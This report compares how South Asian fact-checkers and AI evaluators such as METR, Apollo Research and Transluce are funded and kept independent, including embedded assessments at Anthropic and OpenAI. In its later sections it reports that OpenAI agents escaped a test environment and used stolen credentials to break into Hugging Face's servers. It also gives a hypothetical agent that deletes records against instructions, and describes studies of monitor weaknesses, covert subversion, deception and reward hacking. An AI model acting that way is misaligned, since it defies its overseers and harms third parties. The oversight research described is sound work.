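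Poynter did not name the donor behind SUSTAIN in its announcement. It is probably still Google, since the two rounds cost $1.5 million and the fund had spent only about two thirds of the original gift on grants by May 2025, though administrative costs would have used some of the rest. A selection committee of media professionals, not Google, chooses the recipients, and a separate steering committee of academics and fact-checkers guides the fund. The steering committee listed for the early 2025 round included staff of KRIK in Serbia and Aos Fatos in Brazil, both of which later received SUSTAIN grants. Those staff may have had no part in the decision, but the field is so small that it is hard to find experts whose employers do not need the money.

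Split among a team of five, $30,000 pays each person $500 a month for a year and leaves nothing for rent. The table uses invented salaries and adds a quarter for rent, software and accounting.

| Monthly pay per person | Monthly cost of a team of five | How long $30,000 lasts |
|---|---|---|
| $300 | $1,875 | 16 months |
| $500 | $3,125 | 9.6 months |
| $800 | $5,000 | 6 months |

At the middle rate, the same grant could employ two people for two years. It would therefore suit a team whose host already covers its basic costs. It would also make a large difference to the 14.2% of respondents in IFCN's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report* (2026) with budgets of $20,000 or less. An organisation that spends $300,000 a year would use it up in about five weeks.

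NepalFactCheck.org shows what such a sum can do in a short time. Before the election of 5 March 2026, it used IFCN funding and small contributions from donors it already knew to hire two fact-checkers, pay freelancers and monitor the whole country. According to its account for Poynter, it published 60 fact-checks in the 30 days before the vote and eight more on election day. That was nearly eight times its average monthly output in 2025. An election produces far more claims to check than an ordinary month, so not all of the increase came from the money. It is also unclear how long the site could keep the two new fact-checkers after the grant ran out.

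### Legal defence

Certified fact-checkers facing a lawsuit or arrest can apply for up to $40,000 from a separate fund, IFCN's *Legal Defense Fund*, which Meta and the Google News Initiative finance. An applicant must name a lawyer and supply the legal documents, a budget and the articles at issue. IFCN staff check eligibility, and then an 11-member committee scores the application. The committee may consider whether the case could put someone in prison or bankrupt the organisation, and whether help is available elsewhere. It includes Reporters Without Borders, the IFCN and fact-checkers from eight named regions, none of which is South Asia.

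The fund may be too slow for an emergency like Zubair's arrest in India. A typical review takes up to 15 business days. If he had been eligible and had applied on the day of his arrest, 27 June 2022, he might not have had an answer until 18 July, two days before the Supreme Court ordered his release. He would have needed lawyers in several towns long before then. The fund also covers only one legal phase at a time, so a fact-checker who received money for a bail hearing might have to apply again for the trial.

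The fund cannot pay to keep a lawyer on retainer or for a case the fact-checker brings. A Pakistani fact-checker could ask for help if police charged it under section 26A, but could not use the fund to challenge the section in advance, as Kamra challenged India's fact-check rule. The IFCN also has a Business Continuity Fund, backed by Meta, that pays up to $20,000 per incident for needs such as temporary housing, replacement equipment or staff relocation.

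All these funds put the IFCN between the platforms and the fact-checkers, so a company cannot refuse a grant to a critic. The fact-checkers still depend on the companies' willingness to keep paying in. They also become more dependent on the IFCN, because a fact-checker that loses its certificate can lose its eligibility for Meta's programme, a SUSTAIN grant and legal aid at the same time.

### The price of each way to survive

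A university gives a fact-checker a building, a supply of students and some distance from platforms and political parties. FactWatch borrows staff and other resources from its host university's journalism department, and some of its interns stay on. But a university has its own reasons to avoid offending officials. FactWatch says Bangladesh's University Grants Commission, a public body, approved its host's course on fact-checking. A university that needs such approvals might ask its fact-checkers to be careful, although FactWatch has reported no such request.

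Charities also need official permission. When South Asia Check applied to renew its certificate, it attached a letter from Nepal's foreign ministry showing that Panos South Asia was still in good legal standing. CMR-Nepal is registered with the Kathmandu district administration and the national Social Welfare Council. A government able to delay the host's paperwork could stop either fact-checker without disputing its verdicts.

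A host's other work can also make its fact-checkers look less impartial. In July 2025, CMR-Nepal gave a parliamentary committee its views on a bill to create a media council. It also reviewed the government's social media bill. If a minister made a doubtful claim about either bill, NepalFactCheck.org would have to judge a debate its host had taken part in. The advisory committee offers some protection, but Acharya is both CMR-Nepal's director and the project head of NepalFactCheck.org. The roles overlap even more at FactCheck.lk. According to its *Our Team*, its editor-in-chief, the economist Nishan De Mel, is also Verité's executive director and oversees the final research and editing. His expertise may improve the fact-checks of economic claims, but nobody at FactCheck.lk is senior enough to overrule the head of the think tank.

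Training can bring in money that does not depend on a platform. In 2025 CMR-Nepal ran 12 journalism courses and trained 145 journalists. But some of this income still comes from donors, such as Oslo Metropolitan University, which supported its climate fellowship for women journalists. A charity that replaces a fact-checking grant with a training grant has to deliver different work, and may be just as exposed if the donor leaves. Shrestha also teaches on the courses, which takes time from editing, and the journalists who attend may work for outlets whose mistakes he later has to correct.

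Fact-checkers spend less when they share work. For the 2026 election, NepalFactCheck.org published with OnlineKhabar, one of Nepal's largest news sites, and Himalaya Television, which gave its tiny team a national audience. DigiBanglaTech's *Disinformation Dilemma* (2025) reported that, before Bangladesh's election, Dismislab's owner proposed a non-partisan forum of fact-checkers and journalists. Worldwide, the share of IFCN respondents that worked with others at least monthly rose from 35.3% in 2024 to 58.4% in 2025. But a fact-checker may hesitate to criticise a partner. Acharya and Shrestha write that Nepal's mainstream media have not always welcomed their corrections, and a news site that dislikes a correction can decline to renew the partnership.

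The cheapest way for fact-checkers to cope with a shortage of money is to check less. During the protests, NepalFactCheck.org checked only claims that might lead to violence or feed larger disinformation campaigns, which is a sensible choice for a small team. Among the IFCN's survey respondents, the share covering climate science fell from 75.2% to 55.5% in a year, and the share covering elections and politics fell from 95.6% to 87.6%. The IFCN could not tell whether teams had chosen to narrow their work or had less capacity.

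Fact-checkers give up more independence when they choose topics by subject than when they choose them by urgency. FactWatch's assessor noted in 2022 that FactWatch did not check politicians' statements unless they involved policy decisions or information that might affect the public. That exception is wide, and FactWatch did check rumours about politicians from both main parties. The rule could reflect Meta's exemption for politicians or caution under a repressive law, but the assessor did not explain whether either was the reason. FactCheck.lk, by contrast, has specialised in checking statements by powerful people. Because of Meta's exemption, this kind of work needs a donor, or a host like Verité that will pay for it between grants.

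## METR and other AI evaluators funded by philanthropy

Like FactCheck.lk, METR relies on donors to fund its scrutiny of powerful institutions. The nonprofit studies whether AI companies could lose control of their most advanced systems. It takes no money from those companies, but it makes heavy use of free access to their models. Critics say it is still too close to the industry because of its donors, its staff's friendships and its need for the companies' permission. Evaluators in poorer countries often have a more basic problem, since they can run tests only while someone else supplies the computers or the models.

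### METR's donors and free tokens

METR names more than a dozen supporters on its website. Its first large funding came through The Audacious Project, a programme housed at the conference organisation TED. Other donors include Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and charities that distribute many people's gifts, such as Longview Philanthropy. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also supports METR. A small part of METR's income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing the risk of losing control of AI.

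METR's list of supporters gives no amounts. Longterm Wiki, a machine-compiled reference site, puts METR's share of the Audacious Project money at $17 million, out of $38 million for a joint project with the American research organisation RAND. The site's *Grant to Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR)* records $548,000 from Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025. Both figures are unconfirmed. If they are roughly right, the list does not show that one supporter gave about 30 times as much as another.

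METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies. In *Why donate?*, it also rules out gifts made or directed by employees of frontier developers. This is stricter than an earlier rule that METR's founder, Beth Barnes, described on the Effective Altruism Forum. She wrote that METR would take donations from individual employees of AI companies if they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. Under that rule, Anthropic's staff could in principle have supplied 49% of METR's funding while METR was assessing Anthropic.

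The stricter rule probably costs METR a lot in donations, because employees of AI companies are among the people most able to give, and many of them care about AI safety. Barnes wrote in the same post that fundraising was limiting METR's hiring to some degree, especially as pay at AI companies was rising so fast.

METR still accepts free tokens, the short pieces of text by which developers charge for their models. According to Barnes, several companies gave METR free access for its research even when it was not evaluating any of their models.

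In a hypothetical test, an evaluator gives a model 200 tasks and ten attempts at each, using 5 million tokens per attempt. The test uses 10 billion tokens, which would cost $100,000 at $10 per million. Running it on five models would cost $500,000. A well-funded evaluator could pay this for models already on sale, but no donor can buy it access to a model that the developer has not released.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not be financially or operationally dependent on the company they evaluate. An evaluator that does much of its research with free tokens from that company is arguably operationally dependent on it, even if the company never pays it.

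METR says it reduces its staff's conflicts of interest where possible and discloses the rest in its reports. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes the central test in METR's policy. Staff write down every potential conflict and how the people concerned contributed to the assessment, then ask whether publishing all of this would give a reasonable outsider "materially less trust in the assessment". The test is sensible, but METR applies it to itself, and people who have worked in a small field for years may see nothing odd in ties that would surprise an outsider. The IFCN tries to avoid this problem among fact-checkers by sending an outside assessor.

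### Evaluators that take developers' money

Apollo Research, another evaluator of advanced models, generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market rate, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It wants evaluation to become a normal industry in which evaluators earn a proper income. It refuses pay that depends on the result, and turns down work that would misrepresent its research.

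These rules stop a developer from paying only for a good report, but not from hiring a different evaluator next time. One advantage of fees over gifts is that they can grow with the demand for evaluations. Tech Policy Press's *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropic support unpredictable and insufficient, and proposes that frontier developers pay into a common fund instead.

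Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, also works for developers. Its *Support us* lists model evaluations for xAI in 2025 and a small pilot for Anthropic in 2024. The list also includes METR, for a software engineering benchmark.

Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for examining AI systems, takes a position between METR's and Apollo's. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy* allows payment from developers as long as Transluce discloses it. Transluce had done no paid evaluations by November 2026, but in 2025 it received 32% of its revenue from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted personal donations.

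| | METR | Transluce | Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for evaluations | Has not accepted any from AI companies | Allowed with disclosure | Generally requested, at market rates |
| Other money from developers or their employees | Refused, but accepts free tokens | Allowed with disclosure; 38% of 2025 revenue came from employees | Refuses separate grants and investments from organisations it evaluates |
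| Staff with a financial interest in the developer | Reduces conflicts where possible and discloses the rest | Removes them from the evaluation if the interest is significant | Removes them from the evaluation |

Transluce is the most exposed of the three to donations from people whose employers it may evaluate, but only its policy gives percentages, which show that Anthropic's staff supplied almost a third of its revenue. METR's blanket ban protects better against this conflict of interest, though its list of names does not show how much it depends on any other donor.

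### The conditions in AEF-1

Evaluators also have a shared standard, AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*). The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of 12 organisations, published it on 4 December 2025. According to Transluce's *Governance*, Transluce founded and chairs the Forum.

AEF-1 bars the developer under evaluation from having organisational or financial control over the evaluator. It seems to allow payment, because Transluce wrote its policy to satisfy AEF-1 and that policy allows paid evaluations. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets stricter rules for evaluators working inside AI companies. They may not receive rewards that depend on their findings or have other significant business with frontier developers.

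The standard deals with most conflicts of interest through disclosure. An evaluator must publish a conflict-of-interest policy, follow it, and disclose conflicts relevant to the evaluation. It must also say whether a competitor of the developer owns part of the evaluator, and whether anyone on the evaluation currently works for the developer or a direct competitor.

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises the conditions on access and findings. At a minimum, evaluators must be able to ask the model any question, and ideally they can also examine its internal workings. They need enough computing power to change and rerun tests, and enough time to be thorough. They must also control the scope, the methods and how the results are presented.

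AEF-1 fits the view that independence depends more on who controls an evaluation than on who pays for it. An evaluator that was given a fixed list of 500 questions, two days to run them and a summary to sign would fail almost every AEF-1 condition, even if it charged the developer nothing. If the developer instead paid the full cost of a month's open-ended testing and left the report to the evaluator, the arrangement could meet all the conditions.

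AEF-1 covers one evaluation at a time, whereas an IFCN certificate covers a whole organisation. Evaluators publish the completed AEF-1 checklist with their reports.

### Bak-Coleman's case against AEF-1

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1 misses conflicts of interest that ordinary academic policies catch. AEF-1 runs to about 19 pages and cites 39 works, almost all about AI and about a third by its own authors. He contrasts it with the one-page policy that many medical journals follow, and complains that the Forum ignored a large literature on the subject.

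His clearest example concerns jobs. The checklist's question covers only whether staff "simultaneously work" for the developer or a competitor, so somebody who left the company last month, has just finished a consulting contract, or is considering a job offer can truthfully answer no. The journal *PNAS* asks authors about the previous 48 months.

Bak-Coleman found three cases in which evaluators had ties to a company they assessed. Tom Cunningham left OpenAI, joined METR and worked on its *Frontier Risk Report*, which assessed OpenAI among others, but the report's AEF-1 checklist does not mention his old job. Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on GPT-4o and later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated the model. In METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026, one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic, but the checklist recorded "No" for simultaneous employment.

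Bak-Coleman links to a disclosures section in METR's own report as evidence of the job talks. To its credit, METR evidently disclosed something the checklist did not require. Readers who saw only the checklist would have had a true but misleading answer. But disclosure doesn't settle whether somebody hoping for a job at Anthropic should have helped to assess the company.

AEF-1 bans only the developer under evaluation from controlling the evaluator. A rival could control the evaluator without breaching that rule, although the evaluator would have to disclose the rival's shareholding. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Goodfire, which OpenAI announced as an assessor in November 2026. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire the year before. He does not know whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, and the announcements don't include this information. American heart specialists' rules for writing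 medical guidelines are stricter about rivals. A panel member with ties to a competing drug company can join the discussion but cannot vote on the affected recommendations.

He points out three more gaps. An evaluator could give shares in the developer to a sister, and no question on the checklist would cover it. Donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. And an evaluator may soften its report because it wants the developer to invite it back.

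Most of these gaps would be easy to close. The Forum could ask about the previous four years, pending job offers, rivals, siblings and donors' investments, and the answers might fill half a page. The wish to be invited back is much harder to deal with. Every evaluator that needs unreleased models has it, so disclosing it would not help readers tell which evaluators had held back criticism.

### Donors with a stake in AI companies

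Bak-Coleman's earlier post describes where evaluators get their money and staff. By his account, billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities help create evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. For example, Rajiv Dattani, METR's former chief operating officer and now a board member, was also a founding adviser at Transluce. Page Hedley, who runs another evaluator, Guidelight, advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and later ran the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, which METR lists as a donor.

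Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if oil companies' investors paid for the charities that inspected oil companies. He expects some defenders to answer that donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles, or that former employees have sold theirs. Neither answer would satisfy him, because he objects to the structure and how it looks, whatever the individuals intend. He applies METR's own test and doubts that a reasonable outsider would trust the result. He made his chart of these connections with extensive help from AI and asked readers to report errors, so individual links need checking.

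The newsletter article *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) reports that the largest funder of AI nonprofits is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose main backers are investors in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Open Philanthropy funded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. Gyges accepts that METR has mostly ended this connection, but reports that it recently received $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects that everybody expected the money to reach METR, but admits to having no proof.

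METR's page doesn't name RAND or Coefficient Giving, though its list of supporters ends with "many others". If Gyges is right about the $10 million, this is a serious omission. Even spread over three years, $10 million would exceed the IFCN Code's threshold for naming a funder, which is 5% of revenue, unless METR's revenue were more than about $67 million a year. That seems unlikely for an organisation with about 35 employees.

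The ties show how donors could influence METR, but they do not show that a donor has changed any finding. It is also hard to say which way donors would push. An investor in Anthropic gains if METR is reassuring about Anthropic, but many of the same people give money because they fear advanced AI, and they may find an alarming report more persuasive. Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing safety groups too close to the top AI companies. The groups' links to effective altruism could push them the other way. METR could be both too soft on the companies it knows and too ready to believe in the dangers it was set up to study.

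### Friends, staff numbers and permission to enter

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give evaluators such as METR access close to that of employees, and compared the arrangement to the supervisors who work inside banks. In September 2026, Gyges wrote that METR's independence, staffing and authority are too weak for that comparison.

Gyges puts most weight on METR's social ties to the industry. METR said in one of its reports that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre, Constellation, which also hosts some of those companies' staff. An accountant who had lived with or dated somebody at a company would normally have to leave the company's audit to a colleague. By that standard, Gyges argues, METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic.

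Curi reports that METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, and that one of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined after the investigation ended. That does not show whether his appointment was already being discussed during the investigation. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small, and that people who have worked at frontier developers are well suited to evaluating models.

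That defence is partly right. An outsider with no friends in the industry might not notice when a model is cheating on a test. But an evaluator can hire experienced people and still keep them off reports about their last employer or closest friends. METR's disclosures describe these ties in general terms, but would be more useful if they showed who had withdrawn from which assessment.

Gyges cites METR's figure of about 35 employees, compares it with the thousands at Anthropic, and doubts that more than a tiny fraction of the 35 work directly on evaluating models. METR's website lists at least 25 technical staff, so the shortage may be less extreme than Gyges suggests, though many of them do other research. The number needed also depends on the job. A few experts can test whether a model can copy itself to another computer, but they cannot watch everything that thousands of people and their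 AI agents do inside a company.

Gyges also treats METR's free tokens as income. METR refuses cash from the companies but accepts many millions of dollars' worth of tokens, the main product they sell. METR discloses the tokens and says it uses them for evaluations, research and engineering, and Gyges does not suspect it of reselling them. But the tokens save METR money, and a company could stop supplying them after a harsh report.

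The last objection is that Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time. A bank cannot dismiss its supervisor, who works for a government that can punish the bank. Gyges accuses Amodei of a deliberately misleading comparison and METR of going along with it by not correcting him. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes a more modest statement from several years ago, in which METR said that its early work on GPT-4 and Claude consisted of informal pilots that nobody should consider audits, and that it had not meant to claim it was providing meaningful oversight. That statement does not cover the new access, so METR would have to say again what it can and cannot check.

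METR's work can still be useful even if all these objections are correct. An evaluator that a company can expel may publish something true and embarrassing before it has to leave, but its presence does not prove that the company is under control.

### Designing a test and controlling what it runs on

METR can design its own tests and has enough money to run many of them. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* is about evaluators in a weaker position. Its researchers, from Oxford, the University of the Witwatersrand and the Centre for AI Security and Access, searched for AI evaluation projects in Africa between November 2022 and December 2025. They found more than 200 candidate sources, examined 47 closely and kept 12 projects with enough public documentation. Three researchers coded each project separately, then discussed any disagreements until they reached consensus.

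The study's framework, PAAI (power, access, adequacy and independence), divides power into two parts. Design authority is control over what to test and how to score and report it. Infrastructure authority is control over the money, computers and models the test needs. A team can have one without the other. For example, the African research community Masakhane designed a benchmark called Uhura in six African languages, but ran it on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through the companies' online services, with free credits from OpenAI. Several of Uhura's authors worked for OpenAI.

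Adan and colleagues count a philanthropic grant as the evaluator's own resource for as long as it lasts, but count credits from a provider as only partly the evaluator's, because the provider can withdraw them. By this standard, METR's donations would count as its own, while its free tokens would only partly count. The researchers have not yet studied evaluators in richer countries, but plan to.

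South Asian fact-checkers' experience suggests that the distinction between grants and credits is too simple, because a grant can also stop before the work is finished, as NED's did in 2025. Credits do have an extra drawback when they come from a company whose model is being tested, since a foundation that stops a grant usually has no product in the report.

| Project | Who designed the test | What it ran on | African evaluators' independence |
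|---|---|---|---|
| Sunbird AI (Uganda), speech recognition | Sunbird | Processors paid for by a Hewlett Foundation grant | High |
| SAfriSenti (South Africa), judging the mood of tweets | South African universities | University computers and paid cloud services | High |
| InkubaLM (South Africa), a small language model | Lelapa AI | Free Microsoft credits | Partial |
| Uhura | Masakhane | Developers' online services, with free OpenAI credits | Partial |
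| International test of AI agents | Singapore and the UK, with some tasks from Kenya | The lead institutes' systems | Minimal |
| International multilingual test | Mainly Singapore | Singapore's platform | None documented |

Among the projects that ran evaluations, teams that controlled only the design achieved at most partial independence. This is partly true by definition, as Adan and colleagues admit, because they count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence. The more useful finding is that high independence did not require a huge budget. Sunbird's study used about 20 hours of processor time. SAfriSenti had no special funding and relied on volunteers to label its data, which limited how far it could grow.

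A team in Barcelona tested software for reading fetal ultrasound scans, using images from hospitals in five African countries. Ten people from African institutions became co-authors for collecting images, but all the development and analysis took place in Spain. The team trained the software on a single ordinary graphics card, but giving each hospital one would not have put its staff in charge of the evaluation.

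Free credits also make it hard to plan. IrokoBench, a benchmark in 17 African languages, relied on five short-term sources of support, each with its own application. None of the programmes in the study offers long-term access that renews automatically. The commercial programmes do not disclose their rules on what researchers may publish. A team could spend months translating test questions and then lose access just as a new model came out. None of the African benchmarking projects reported access to models before release, so their results could not affect the developer's decision to launch.

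The researchers also compared the projects with AEF-1 and found that none of the eight evaluations with an African evaluator documented all the standard's conditions. They note that few academic evaluations anywhere would, and that AEF-1 suits some of these projects badly because it deals with outside evaluations of companies' systems. They warn that the organisations that wrote such standards mostly had the necessary computers and access already. A volunteer team might have to abandon its project over a condition that METR could meet with a few emails.

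### Kenya's role in the international tests

To see whether the same division appears among richer countries, Adan and colleagues examined three joint tests by an international network of government AI institutes. They made 29 records, one for each institute's part in each test.

In February 2025 Kenya joined a test of two openly available models in ten languages. Singapore ran the models on its own platform and wrote the scoring guide, while Kenyan staff checked and analyzed the Kiswahili answers. In July 2025 Kenya took a larger part in a test of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. It created ten tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, which are familiar risks in Kenya. But Singapore ran those tasks and scored them with its own tools, and the published record does not show that Kenya has the right to run them again.

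Four institutes outside the leadership contributed substantially to the design of the agent test. Kenya's was the only one of the four with no record of running a model. Canada's institute has no recorded model runs in any of the tests either, so poverty does not fully explain Kenya's lack of them. The Canadian staff translated and analysed Cantonese and Farsi, work much like that of the Kenyan staff.

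The study relies entirely on documents, which may omit work that an institute did and can't show whether Kenya wanted to run the models, agreed to specialise or had no choice. The 12 African projects were also chosen from those with a good public record, so they may not be typical. Adan and colleagues plan to interview the people involved. So far, their evidence shows that Kenya helped to write a test but had no documented way to repeat it. They recommend that each participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the test.

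### Telugu and Hindi without an Indian institute

The same tests included languages in which Indian fact-checkers work every day. In the agent test, automated scorers disagreed with human reviewers in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the scoring model. Disagreement was generally highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. In the earlier multilingual test, the scorer and the reviewers disagreed on 15% of Telugu answers.

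None of the ten institutes in these tests came from South Asia, so the people best placed to notice a bad verdict in Telugu had no institute of their own taking part. This doesn't prove that their absence caused the errors. The network has since finished its first best-practice guidance, which AISI says will support the growing number of outside evaluators. A South Asian team that adopted it would be using guidance from a network in which its government had no member institute during the joint tests.

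Suppose an Indian fact-checker wanted to test whether a popular chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in Telugu. Its editors would know the language and the local rumours, and could probably write better questions than METR. But it would have to buy tokens or ask the chatbot's developer for free ones. Adan and colleagues cite research showing that useful output costs more in languages with little training data, while providers charge in dollars. If each Telugu answer used three times as many tokens as an English one, a $10,000 credit would pay for only a third as many questions. The fact-checker would have to apply for more credits to test the next version of the chatbot, and the developer could refuse.

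## Evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Evaluators with tokens, whether free or paid for, can test a model from outside the company that made it, but they can't learn how the company trains the model, what its staff use it for, or who would notice if it misbehaved. During 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting small teams of evaluators into their offices to investigate these matters. Anthropic's terms are more generous, but both companies can remove evidence from the evaluators' reports, and neither has to invite them back.

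### What an outside tester cannot see

Most outside evaluators reach a model through an API, a connection that lets them send it questions and receive answers. OpenAI says in *strengthening safety with external testing* that it has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. Such tests can show what a model can do. But frontier developers also use their most capable models inside the company, where the danger depends partly on what the models are allowed to access, which software monitors them, and whether an employee reads the warnings. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at the AI governance group GovAI, points out that testing through an API reveals little about these conditions.

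Suppose an AI agent inside a company deletes the records of an experiment despite instructions to keep them. An outside evaluator could give the same model a thousand simulated versions of the task and count how often it deletes something. But only someone inside could find out whether the company's software detected the real deletion, whether and when an employee looked at the alert, and whether the agent can still delete files.

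In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed a real and much more serious incident. A swarm of its agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were seeking information for a task, Kelvin Chan of the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators on a company's premises can see more sensitive material under tighter security. If the company instead sent them copies of some internal records, it would have less control over who saw those copies. Evaluators on site can also ask the engineer who knows the system about an odd result. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators may come across trade secrets by accident, that the company may fear what they will find, and that both sides lose working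 time.

Embedded assessments resemble inspections in nuclear plants, meat plants and banks, except that METR and the other AI evaluators enter by contract rather than by legal right.

### From the first pilot to the chief executives' pledges

In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the software Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several weaknesses the company had not known about. Charnock and colleagues call this the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems.

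Around the same time, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models as part of a broader pilot. This included access to raw chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from exceptions it marks, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

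After the Hugging Face break-in, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done. They could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material to review that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. In a separate exercise, two employees of METR and Redwood spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring. METR announced in October that they too had found new weaknesses.

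All of these visits were short, and the companies had agreed to them one at a time. Dario Amodei's September 2026 pledge for Anthropic, which Gyges quotes, was for "ongoing" access. He wanted the embedded team to check whether Anthropic followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess how the company trained its models as well as the finished products. He wanted other developers to do the same. He argued that without such checks, nobody could verify a company's promise to slow AI development.

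Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI on 12 September. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support. Ten days later OpenAI published four areas it wanted outside assessors to test and seven principles for their work. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), one principle was that the company should have time to fix problems before anyone published them.

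### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had started work. They have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face. These other evaluators get less access than METR and narrower rights to publish. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

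Anthropic gave up the right to veto METR's reports. It said it could require METR to remove information only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customers' data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. Sizov's Ukrainian report *Anthropic allows independent researchers to look "under the hood"* (2026) quotes these terms from the company's announcement.

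The first large report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), appeared three weeks later. It assesses how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and noted that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing the redacted information.

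METR also wrote that Anthropic had the right to redact "any non-public information" from the report, which is much broader than the categories Anthropic had announced in October. There may be an innocent explanation, such as the work having begun under an older agreement. Still, the only large report so far gives little reason to expect Anthropic's redactions to be narrow in practice.

The lost evidence matters more in AI than it would in a settled field. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that research on losing control of AI is too young for anyone to rely on an evaluator's verdict alone. Companies don't make standard claims that an auditor could confirm, and researchers have no agreed way to measure whether a powerful system might try to escape human control. METR noted that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

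In a hypothetical report, an evaluator concludes that AI has made a company's research 50% faster, based on a staff survey, a log of experiments and a comparison of training results. The company redacts the log and the comparison. Readers see only the 50% figure and the survey, so they can't tell whether the missing evidence was strong or whether they would have interpreted it differently. A fact-checker that published a verdict without its sources would breach the IFCN's Code.

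Still, Anthropic did not stop METR from disagreeing with it. On the same day, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's August report. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR's findings about faster research also led some people to call for new regulation, according to NPR. A company worried only about its image would probably not have welcomed those calls.

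### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first assessors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols on matters such as staff interviews, conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Each assessor has its own subject and limits.

Apollo Research has the largest known team, with six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will study subversion, a model's covert attempts to get around the controls on it. They want to know whether training encourages it, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened during OpenAI's internal use, and whether anyone reading the model's reasoning would notice. Apollo will write two reports. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published by Apollo, calls Apollo's right to explain its working conditions publicly an essential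 part of the deal.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not solely because a finding is unfavourable. Under a stricter rule for interviews, Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes both terms.

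Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team skipped a safety check before a training run. If Apollo finds the gap in the run's records, it can publish the finding. If there are no records, it has to ask OpenAI. If OpenAI declines to confirm the story, Apollo can report that it asked, that OpenAI declined, and how this limits its conclusions. The rule keeps office gossip out of the reports. A fact-checker would also look for a second source, but wouldn't need a minister's confirmation before quoting one of the minister's officials.

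Transluce has a six-week pilot starting in early December. Its team will review the tests OpenAI uses to find deception, manipulation and "reward hacking", in which a model earns a high score without doing the task properly. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest public account of any assessor's terms:

- OpenAI must approve each embedded staff member and can check them for security problems and conflicts of interest.
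- Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.
- Transluce accepts no payment. OpenAI supplies computing power, devices and desks.
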